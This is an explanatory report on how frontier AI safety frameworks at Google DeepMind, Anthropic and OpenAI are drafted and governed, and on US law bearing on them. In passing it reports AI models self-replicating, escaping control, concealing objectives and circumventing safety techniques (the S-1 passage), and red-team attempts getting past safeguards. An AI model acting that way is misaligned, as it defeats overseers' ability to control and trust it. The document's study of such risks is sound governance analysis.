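# The legal and governance design of frontier AI safety frameworks at Google DeepMind and other developers

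## What a frontier safety framework is and how it works

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds highly capable AI models states which abilities it treats as dangerous, how it will look for them, and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The frameworks address severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The first such policy appeared in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve.

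Researchers define frontier safety frameworks in slightly different ways. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga and colleagues, 2024) describes them as risk management policies that outline how a company intends to keep risk at an acceptable level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that they should justify how the company's practices keep risk acceptable. A list of sensible practices could meet the first definition, but the second also requires the company to argue that those practices are enough.

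A framework differs from an ordinary safety policy because it is conditional. In what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments", a company describes a level of ability in advance and commits to a specific response if a model reaches it. Companies often define the ability level more firmly than the response. Stelling and colleagues found that they tend to promise to develop safeguards but seldom specify them beforehand.

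### The five working parts

A capability threshold is a description, usually in words, of a level of model ability that triggers further assessment or safeguards. Google's cyber threshold, for example, is reached when a model gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff set these thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm and asking what minimum set of abilities a model would need. Google calls each of these thresholds a Critical Capability Level (CCL). In April 2026 it added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe.

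Developers cannot directly test whether a model would cause a disaster, so they test proxies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a set of cyber tests in which a model attempted undergraduate, graduate and professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, which require it to break into a practice system. Testers added eight challenges in skills such as reconnaissance and tool development. The model stayed below both cyber capability thresholds but crossed an alert threshold, a lower line that developers set to have warning before the next round of tests.

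Safeguards come in two main kinds. Deployment safeguards limit what users can do with the model. Developers can train it to refuse certain requests, monitor its use, and check who their customers are. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because someone who steals them may be able to remove every other protection.

The risk that remains after safeguards are applied is called residual risk. A governance body, which may be a committee, officer or board, must decide whether that risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework names a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews and approves the threat models behind the framework's thresholds. Google's framework refers to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying it.

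Disclosure is the last part. The company tells the public, a government or both what it tested and what it found.

Not every framework includes all of these elements. METR found deployment safeguards and some form of accountability in all twelve policies, but capability thresholds in only nine. Nine policies set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development.

### One model, from a test result to a release

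Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron. The company, the model and the numbers are invented, but the steps follow the usual order. The company tests the model's capabilities, adds safeguards, and then analyzes the residual risk.

A model reaches the cyber threshold in the company's framework if it lets attackers of modest skill carry out attacks on hospitals or power grids that would otherwise be beyond them. The company's security staff have created forty practice intrusions to test for this. They think a model at the cyber threshold would complete about thirty, and they have set the alert threshold at twenty. Heron completes twenty-three, which puts it above the alert threshold.

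The alert requires the company to investigate further but does not block anything yet. Testers give Heron better tools, more computing time and more attempts, because a model tested under poor conditions can look weaker than it is. Heron's score rises to twenty-nine, and outside specialists read through what it did.

In many real cases, the process ends with a model reaching an alert threshold but not the critical capability level (CCL). Gemini 3.1 Pro did this for cyber risk, according to its model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that annotates company documents. Google kept its safeguards running. A developer may also conclude that its alert was too sensitive. Google's framework lets staff move an alert threshold if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL.

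Heron's case is harder because twenty-nine is close to thirty, and thirty was an educated guess. The specialists disagree, and the company decides to treat the threshold as reached. Google faced a comparable doubt in October 2026 with its Gemini 4 Argon model. It wrote, in a passage reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it "cannot rule out" that the model without safeguards was approaching several thresholds, including the cyber CCL. Google's framework calls for a safety case only once a model has reached a CCL, so this statement by itself doesn't settle whether one was required.

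All this time, the company's engineers have been using Heron to write code. Use of a model by its developer's staff is called internal deployment. Outside criminals cannot misuse a model that only employees can reach, so Google's framework requires misuse safeguards only for external release. But a model that builds the company's security systems or helps train its own successor could do damage inside the company before any release. Google calls such uses "high-risk internal deployments" and requires a review of them when a model has reached the framework's thresholds for automated AI research or for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

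The company now builds Heron's safeguards. It trains the model to refuse requests for attack tools, installs a monitor that flags suspicious sessions, and moves the weights to more tightly controlled servers. A red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, makes five hundred attempts. Twelve get past the refusals, and the monitor catches ten of those.

Staff put these results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. The top claim in Heron's case is that releasing it to verified business customers will not materially increase the harm from cyberattacks. This rests on narrower claims about refusals, monitoring, how quickly the company can close an account, and the security of the weights, each with test results attached. Stelling and colleagues list three kinds of argument that safety cases typically use.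 The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Heron's score rules out the first argument, and the third offers little assurance when a human attacker hides his purpose. The case therefore depends on the safeguards, which missed two of the five hundred attempts.

A committee reads the case and can approve the release, refuse it, ask for more work or narrow the terms. Its members notice that the red team tested with verified business accounts but not anonymous ones, so they approve a release to two hundred vetted customers and postpone the public launch. Both would count as external deployment, which covers any release outside the company, however small. Google staged Argon's release in a similar way. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*,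 an AFP report in The Standard, describes a first release only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, with early access for the US government.

On the day of release, the company publishes a system card describing Heron's test results and safeguards. Staff then watch for misuse. When an updated Heron is ready some months later, they run a shorter check to see whether its abilities have grown enough to warrant reopening the safety case.

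### Documents that resemble a framework

A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a system card (Google says "model card") covers one. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google says such cards are meant to provide essential information on a model, including its known limitations and safety performance. Google also publishes longer reports on individual models, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which applied the framework to that model. Google DeepMind says on its website that its safety reports contain the full results and its model cards summarize them. Mowshowitz put Argon's model card at 14 pages and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) at 217. Checking whether a company kept the promises in its framework requires comparing them with what the card or report shows it did.

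A specification of model behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, sets out how a model should act, including which requests it should refuse and whose instructions come first. A frontier safety framework governs the company. For example, a specification would prohibit Heron from writing attack tools, while the framework would set how reliably Heron must refuse to write them before the company may sell it.

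Statements of AI principles are broader than safety frameworks. Google presents its framework as one part of a larger set of responsibility practices, consistent with its AI Principles. Principles express values for a whole business and usually lack the trigger that a framework depends on, which is a defined event after which the company must act.

### Duties, intentions and options

Engineers can write the threshold and design the tests, but the verb determines whether the company has to run them. A framework is therefore a legal text as well as a technical one. A drafter can write each of the five parts with at least three degrees of obligation, as these invented clauses illustrate.

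| Part | As a duty | As an intention | As an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A model that meets this description has reached the threshold. | We aim to assess models against this description. | We may take this description into account. |
| Tests | We will test every new model before release. | We intend to test our models regularly. | We may run further tests. |
| Safeguards | We will apply these safeguards before release. | We aim to apply proportionate safeguards. | Safeguards may include the following. |
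| Decision | No release without the safety committee's written approval. | We seek senior review of major releases. | Staff may refer a release to the committee. |
| Disclosure | We will publish the results on the day of release. | We aim to share results with governments. | We may consider sharing results. |

Google's version 3.1 contains all three strengths of commitment. It sets a duty that external deployments of a model that has reached a threshold "take place only after" the governance function finds the residual risk acceptable. It states an intention that the company will "aim to share" information with government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company "may also consider" telling other outside organisations. Wording can also become firmer between versions. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote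 "We intend to evaluate" its most powerful models regularly. Version 3.1 states that the company assesses each new frontier model before its first external deployment, although a footnote allows an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

When a framework states a duty, outsiders can ask a question with a definite answer, such as whether a release came before its approval. A stated intention gives them less to assess, since a company can fail to do what it honestly intended without breaking its word. An option gives them almost nothing, because a company that says it "may consider" disclosure can stay silent and still comply.

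Google's release clause is firmly worded, but it requires only that Google obtain a judgement on whether a risk is "acceptable". The framework does not name the body that makes this judgement or set a numerical threshold for "acceptable". An outsider with access to the records could confirm that someone made the judgement, but would find it much harder to show that the judgement was wrong.

A company can reasonably argue for discretionary language, meaning words such as "may" or "as appropriate" that leave it free to act or not. Microsoft argues in its framework, in a passage that METR quotes, that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while methods of risk assessment are still at an early stage. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic when there is technical uncertainty. They object that companies keep it even for decisions as significant as pausing development,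 so outsiders can neither predict what a company will do nor establish afterwards whether it kept its commitments. They suggest that current frameworks are better at helping a company learn than at helping outsiders hold it to account.

The defence is stronger for safeguards than for governance. A fixed list of safeguards could commit a company to the wrong ones, since nobody knows which will stop next year's attacks. But scientific uncertainty does not seem to prevent a company from naming the committee that makes decisions. Stelling and colleagues write that governance practices can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that do not exist yet.

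California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will" in the framework, though this is an inference from the incentives, not from evidence of what any lawyer advised.

### What outsiders can learn about the drafting

Published versions are the best evidence of how a framework has changed. Google has issued four since May 2024, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4. Comparing versions shows which words changed and when, but the reasons are harder to recover. Google's version 3.1 ends with a list of six changes, including the new TCLs and a description of internal governance, but gives only dates for the earlier versions. In a blog post on version 3.0, Google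 DeepMind (2025) explained that it had sharpened its CCL definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance, but it did not mention any alternatives that the drafters rejected. Stelling and colleagues point out that without change logs that justify each revision, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment.

Footnotes and templates give some clues about which sources influenced a framework. The first footnote in Google's version 3.1 cites British government guidance, METR's collection of policies, and documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so the drafters evidently consulted their rivals' texts. METR (2025) also wrote an example framework, with ready-made headings for topics such as internal-use risk reports and who is responsible for what. A company whose headings match METR's may have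 borrowed them, or may have been responding to the same legal requirements.

Version 3.1 of the framework names no authors. Staff sign some related posts, and Dragan and Popa (2026) signed *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, but a byline on a post about one model does not identify who wrote the framework. In the framework, Google mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews among the internal procedures for putting it into practice. This indicates that lawyers help apply the document, but not how much of the text they wrote.

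Interviews and testimony can reveal motives that published texts don't. Each is one person's account, often given after the event, and the speaker may have a position to defend. Unlike an interview, testimony under oath carries a penalty for lying. Companies normally keep early drafts, marked-up copies and minutes of approval meetings private, and legal privilege generally protects their lawyers' advice. Unless a participant speaks or a court orders disclosure, an outsider can show that a clause became weaker but can only infer who wanted the change.

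## 2023 to May 2024: the first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first three frameworks within eight months of one another, and no law required them to. Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish one.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023

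Anthropic released its policy on 19 September 2023 and credited the approach to ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, meaning harms that an AI model directly causes, that would not have happened without the model, and that are on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023).

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks allow, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself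 and keep itself running. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic set a numerical test for self-replication. Staff would give the model tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, such as secretly altering another language model so that it insults anyone who asks its birthday. The model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

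Anthropic promised to run its tests every three months and each time "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. If a model crossed a test threshold and the next level's security measures weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and then investigate. If the test was oversensitive, staff would write a better one and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to ASL-3, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If it had already passed ASL-3, staff would lock down the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would decide whether to delete them.

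Anthropic made firm commitments. It wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when its safety work fell behind, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could release an ASL-3 model only after expert red-teamers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from the model. Anthropic pointed out that this went further than a promise to carry out red-teaming, which a company can keep whatever the result. In a footnote, it said that when it measured how much risk a model added, it would not include what other companies' language models could already do in the baseline, since that could lead to a "race to the bottom".

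Still, Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governing body. Anthropic also foresaw "a substantial loosening" of the policy in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do this only in consultation with governments. Anthropic replaced version 1.0 with version 2.0 in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), and rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

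### OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework, December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. OpenAI would grade its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would grade each model with and without safeguards. A model would rate high for biological threats, for instance, if it gave someone who had taken an introductory university biology course enough help to create one.

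OpenAI could release a model only if its grade with safeguards in place was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or below. Apart from tighter security, OpenAI could choose which safeguards to use, as long as they brought the grade down. It noted that limiting a release to trusted parties might be enough.

Under the framework, OpenAI would stop development only if a model was very capable. In cybersecurity, for example, a model could rate critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity, in all software projects, without human help. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, but he thought the critical thresholds were too high and the text vague in several places. He also noted that the framework relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

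OpenAI's wording was less consistent than Anthropic's. It stated the two limits as rules about which models "can be deployed" or developed, but in the passage on scoring it wrote that it was "aiming to keep" the remaining risk at medium or below. It called pausing a potentially necessary "last resort". It promised independent audits, but its worked examples made them conditional on finding qualified auditors. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, which the board could reverse. OpenAI later replaced the four grades with two thresholds, High and Critical, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains.

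### Google DeepMind's version 1.0, May 2024

Google DeepMind outlined its early ideas in October 2023, in a reply to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. It was exploring a scheme in which staff would assign each model to a risk category before training, based on its projected performance (Google DeepMind, 2023). An expert committee could later relax the safeguards if the evidence supported doing so.

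Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. By then the company had replaced risk categories with thresholds for specific abilities. The framework listed seven Critical Capability Levels in four domains (Google DeepMind, 2024).

| Domain | CCL | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Autonomy level 1 | Acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware |
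| Biosecurity | Bio amateur enablement level 1 | Significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Bio expert enablement level 1 | Significantly help an expert develop new biological threats that could cause a severe incident |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks, such as on national infrastructure |
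| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 1 | Significantly speed up research at a leading AI lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
| Machine learning R&D | Machine Learning R&D level 2 | Fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

The only number in these definitions is the tripling of algorithmic progress, which Google offered as an example. Google framed all four domains, including autonomy, around people misusing or mismanaging a model, and left misaligned AI for a future version of the framework.

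Google called the framework "exploratory", said it was piloting it, and expected it to change substantially. Much of the text described a system that Google was still building and aimed to have implemented by early 2025. Google thought this would be well before the risks materialized, and *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described them as "beyond the reach of present-day models".

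Google's wording on tests was also soft. It was "aiming" to run its "early warning evaluations" at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic had written that it "will conduct" its tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute.

Google wrote that if a model triggered an early warning before suitable safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. There is a reasonable case for the second option, because the warning may be a false alarm and a better test could show that the model is still well short of the CCL. Anthropic had also allowed for false alarms, but it had to stop training while it checked, whereas Google could continue. Google's stated aim was stricter than this procedure. No model was to reach a CCL without "appropriate"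 security, and Google would not deploy a model that had reached one without "appropriate" deployment safeguards.

Google's framework described five levels of security, from ordinary company practice to systems in which people generally cannot reach the model weights at all, and four levels of deployment safeguards. At deployment level 2, Google could release a model only after showing that its safeguards met a target based on a safety case. But Google put off deciding which of these levels each Critical Capability Level (CCL) would require, so a reader in May 2024 could not tell whether a model that fully automated cyberattacks would need a safety case before release.

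Google also did not identify its decision-makers in version 1.0, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both named theirs. It wrote that "we will formulate a response plan" when a model triggered a warning, but it did not specify who would approve the plan, who could lift a hold, or who could amend the framework. Google DeepMind already had suitable bodies. Its October 2023 reply had described a Responsibility and Safety Council of senior leaders, which recommended whether a model should go ahead and on what conditions. The council had been meeting regularly for more than five years, but version 1.0 did not mention it.

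Dragan and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Team coordinated the "cross-functional effort" behind the framework. This indicates that other parts of the company contributed, but not whether its lawyers did. Dragan and colleagues also wrote that any safeguard plan should consider "the overall balance of benefits and risks", which gave whoever made the decision a further reason not to stop.

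Google made few commitments to inform or involve outsiders. It said it was "exploring" internal policies on alerting relevant bodies when a model met a test threshold, and that it would explore how to involve independent third parties. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged readers to compare the six-page document with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, each more than twenty pages long. Google DeepMind replaced version 1.0 with version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, and the current text is version 3.1, from April 2026.

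### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May, the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in which sixteen organisations promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The US signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. According to METR, four more organisations joined later.

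Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It also agreed to explain how it chose them, give specific examples, and take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". Under a definition near the end of the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which is of some use to outsiders.

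The Seoul commitment on halting was stricter than Google's clause of four days earlier. Signatories would continue to develop and deploy a model only if they assessed that the residual risk would stay below their thresholds. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could achieve that. Google's clause had allowed better testing as an alternative to halting. Under the Seoul text, a company could still use better tests to find out whether a model was dangerous, but not to justify going ahead with one whose risk was too high. However, each company set its own thresholds and assessed the risk itself, so a company that set its thresholds high enough would never have to stop.

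The signatories promised to develop internal governance and accountability arrangements and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". Google's version 1.0 had assigned no decision-making roles, so it did not yet show how Google would keep this promise.

Companies committed to report publicly on how they were carrying out their promises, with a wide exception for details that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted actors, such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". They also had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company could comply by stating that none did. If a company changed its approach, it had to explain why in a public update.

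The commitments were voluntary, with no penalties and no one named to check compliance. For the largest developers, binding rules have since superseded the promise to publish. Stelling and colleagues cite California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, under which developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a framework.

### Who met the deadline

The signatories had until the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, to publish their frameworks. An undated copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, appears to come from around that time, since it includes xAI's draft but not the framework that NVIDIA published soon afterwards. METR listed ten of the original sixteen signatories. Nine had a finished or beta framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had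 published only a draft.

METR put two less clear cases, IBM and Samsung, outside its main list. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no framework, and METR still listed all four as missing in a later version.

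Anthropic and Google DeepMind had revised their frameworks since Seoul, Google DeepMind only six days before the Paris summit. In its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), dated 7 February, OpenAI relied on its beta framework of December 2023, which predated the commitments.

The Seoul text also specified what a framework should contain, so publishing a document on time did not necessarily fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), which tracked the companies' compliance, concluded on 19 February that most of the sixteen had failed to meet at least one part of what they had signed. It named Mistral AI, which had published nothing, as well as xAI, which had a draft framework, and Meta, which had a finished one.

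## What the law already attached to a voluntary safety promise

No statute required the first frameworks, but US law already had rules for public statements a company makes about its product, and a published safety promise is such a statement. The government can sue if the promise misleads customers, and investors can sue if it misleads them. A person injured by a model can use the promise as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Shareholders can ask whether the board ever checked that staff were keeping the promise.

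The companies' lawyers presumably had these rules in mind, since corporate lawyers routinely check public statements for deception and securities fraud.

How much a drafter's choice of words matters is easiest to see in a single invented sentence. Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model that reached its cyber threshold, had published one of these:

- **Firm:** "We will not release a model that has reached our cyber threshold until outside experts have tested its safeguards."
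- **Hedged:** "We aim to test safeguards, with outside input as appropriate, before releasing models that may pose serious cyber risks."

Suppose also that the company later opened Heron to the public, and its executives knew that only its own staff had tested it. Criminals then used Heron to shut down a hospital's computers.

### Deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In its 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, it set out three elements of deception:

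1. A company makes a representation, omits something or follows a practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It would be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that it succeeded.

Privacy policies are the closest precedent. In the 1990s no general federal law required a website to have one, but a company that published a policy was describing its own conduct, and the FTC could take action if the description was misleading. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of misleading members about how it would use their personal details. GeoCities settled without admitting wrongdoing.

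Under this test, the firm sentence about Heron is false. It is also an express claim, which the FTC presumes to be material. For the hedged sentence, the FTC would have to argue that a reasonable reader took it to mean that outside testing was a working practice at the company. That argument would be decent if the company had never hired an outside tester, and weak if it had used outside testers for every earlier model and then skipped one.

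A company can face a deception claim even when its promise is cautiously worded. The hotel group Wyndham told customers that it made "commercially reasonable efforts" to protect their data but did not guarantee security. After hackers broke in three times, the FTC alleged that Wyndham had lacked basic protections such as firewalls. A federal judge allowed the deception claim to proceed in 2014, but Wyndham settled the following year, so no court decided whether it had deceived anyone.

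An AI developer would have a better defence than Wyndham in one respect, because few consumers read a frontier safety framework and the company could argue that it wrote the document for governments and researchers. The FTC judges a statement from the standpoint of its target audience, so this argument would weaken if sales staff quoted the framework to a hospital's purchasing department.

The penalties for a first offence are also limited. In deception cases of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed one of the agency's main ways to recover customers' money. The greater risk comes from the order, which commonly lasts twenty years and carries civil penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order. An AI developer that settled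 on similar terms could become legally bound to keep its voluntary promise.

Changing a promise can also create legal trouble. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, a seller of educational products, with applying a loosened privacy policy to personal information it had collected under a stricter one. A developer that loosens its safety framework has a stronger defense, because the new version normally applies to future models. But a customer who signed a long contract because of the old version might object.

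### The FTC's 2026 investigation

The FTC is using these powers to investigate AI developers, but it has disclosed very little about what it suspects. A spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026 but declined to comment further, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). In ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior official described an inquiry into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers.

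On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas that an agency can issue before it decides whether to sue. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) relies on one unnamed source for their contents. According to that source, each demand ran to more than fifty pages and covered security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also said that the FTC planned to compel top executives to testify and would later send demands to third-party AI organisations.

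None of this establishes that the FTC is investigating the companies' frameworks. A demand for documents on safeguarding practices would probably cover them, and an agency building a deception case would want to compare marketing claims with incident records, but both points are inferences. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* goes beyond the evidence by describing an investigation focused heavily on whether the companies took reasonable precautions. That focus does not appear in the Axios report it cites. Curi names only Anthropic and OpenAI as recipients, not Google. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

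The investigation covers unfair acts as well as deceptive ones, and careful drafting gives little protection against a charge of unfairness. The FTC can call a practice unfair without finding a false statement, if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. If Heron's release met that description, the company could face an unfairness charge under either version of the sentence.

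On the day the FTC sent its demands, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under their states' consumer protection laws. According to Curi, they allege that OpenAI misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That is a different subject from the severe risks in the Preparedness Framework, but the suit shows that state officials will use general consumer law against an AI company's safety claims.

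### Misleading investors

Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, investors must show that a company made a materially false or misleading statement knowingly or with extreme recklessness. They must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Courts dismiss many of these cases at the outset because the statement was what lawyers call puffery, meaning it was too general for a reasonable investor to rely on.

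In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the health insurer Cigna had said in its annual reports that it had policies and procedures for complying with the law, and its executives had praised integrity in a code of ethics. The government then suspended Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures, and its share price fell. The federal appeals court in New York called the code's statements "a textbook example of puffery". It found the annual reports too tentative and generic to support a claim, partly because Cigna had described how complicated and changeable the rules were.

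The same court had reached the opposite result five years earlier, when it let investors proceed with a case against JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. JinkoSolar had told investors about its pollution-control equipment and its environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day, while its controls were allegedly failing. The company didn't have to describe its controls in such detail, but the detail gave investors a reason to think they worked.

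The firm sentence about Heron resembles JinkoSolar's description because it identifies a control and specifies when the company will use it. The hedged sentence is closer to Cigna's. A court would probably treat "we aim to test safeguards" as an aspiration, unless investors could show that the company had no such aim. Even with the firm sentence, investors would need to prove that the statement mattered to the share price. This would be easier against a company that sells little besides AI models than against Google's parent, Alphabet, which earns most of its money elsewhere.

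Alphabet has nonetheless faced a similar claim. In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California allowed a fraud claim over those reports to proceed, but dismissed claims based on vaguer statements about the company's commitment to privacy. For anyone drafting a framework, the case illustrates that a routine update issued when staff know of a specific problem can create legal risk even if a general promise does not.

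Rule 10b-5 covers private share sales too, so it already applied to Anthropic and OpenAI when they published their first frameworks. A public offering adds liability under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Directors are also liable unless they can show that they made a reasonable investigation. Congress has protected many forecasts by listed companies from private lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings.

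Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 registration document, and the public version appeared on 26 October. Press accounts focus on the filing's warnings rather than on the Responsible Scaling Policy. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the whole document at 335 pages. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

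*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A framework depends on tests, so an investor could reasonably compare this warning with any confident claim that Anthropic's tests keep risk acceptable. The wording is consistent with the Alphabet case because it presents the circumvention as something that had already happened and only the loss of measurement as a possibility. If Anthropic already knew of such a loss, "may" could itself be misleading.

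Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is a commentator's reading, but the incentive he describes is plausible, because securities law gives a company good reason to disclose risks at length and much less reason to promise to give up revenue to reduce them.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, reports that OpenAI has also filed a confidential S-1. Until a version becomes public, outsiders cannot tell how OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework to investors.

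### Negligence and what other companies do

The hospital that criminals attacked with Heron's help could sue the company for negligence even if the hospital had never seen the company's framework. It would have to show that the company owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused its losses.

Courts treat industry custom as one piece of evidence of reasonable care, but they decide for themselves what care requires. The leading case concerns two tugboats, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, which lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed forecasts that would have sent them into port. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

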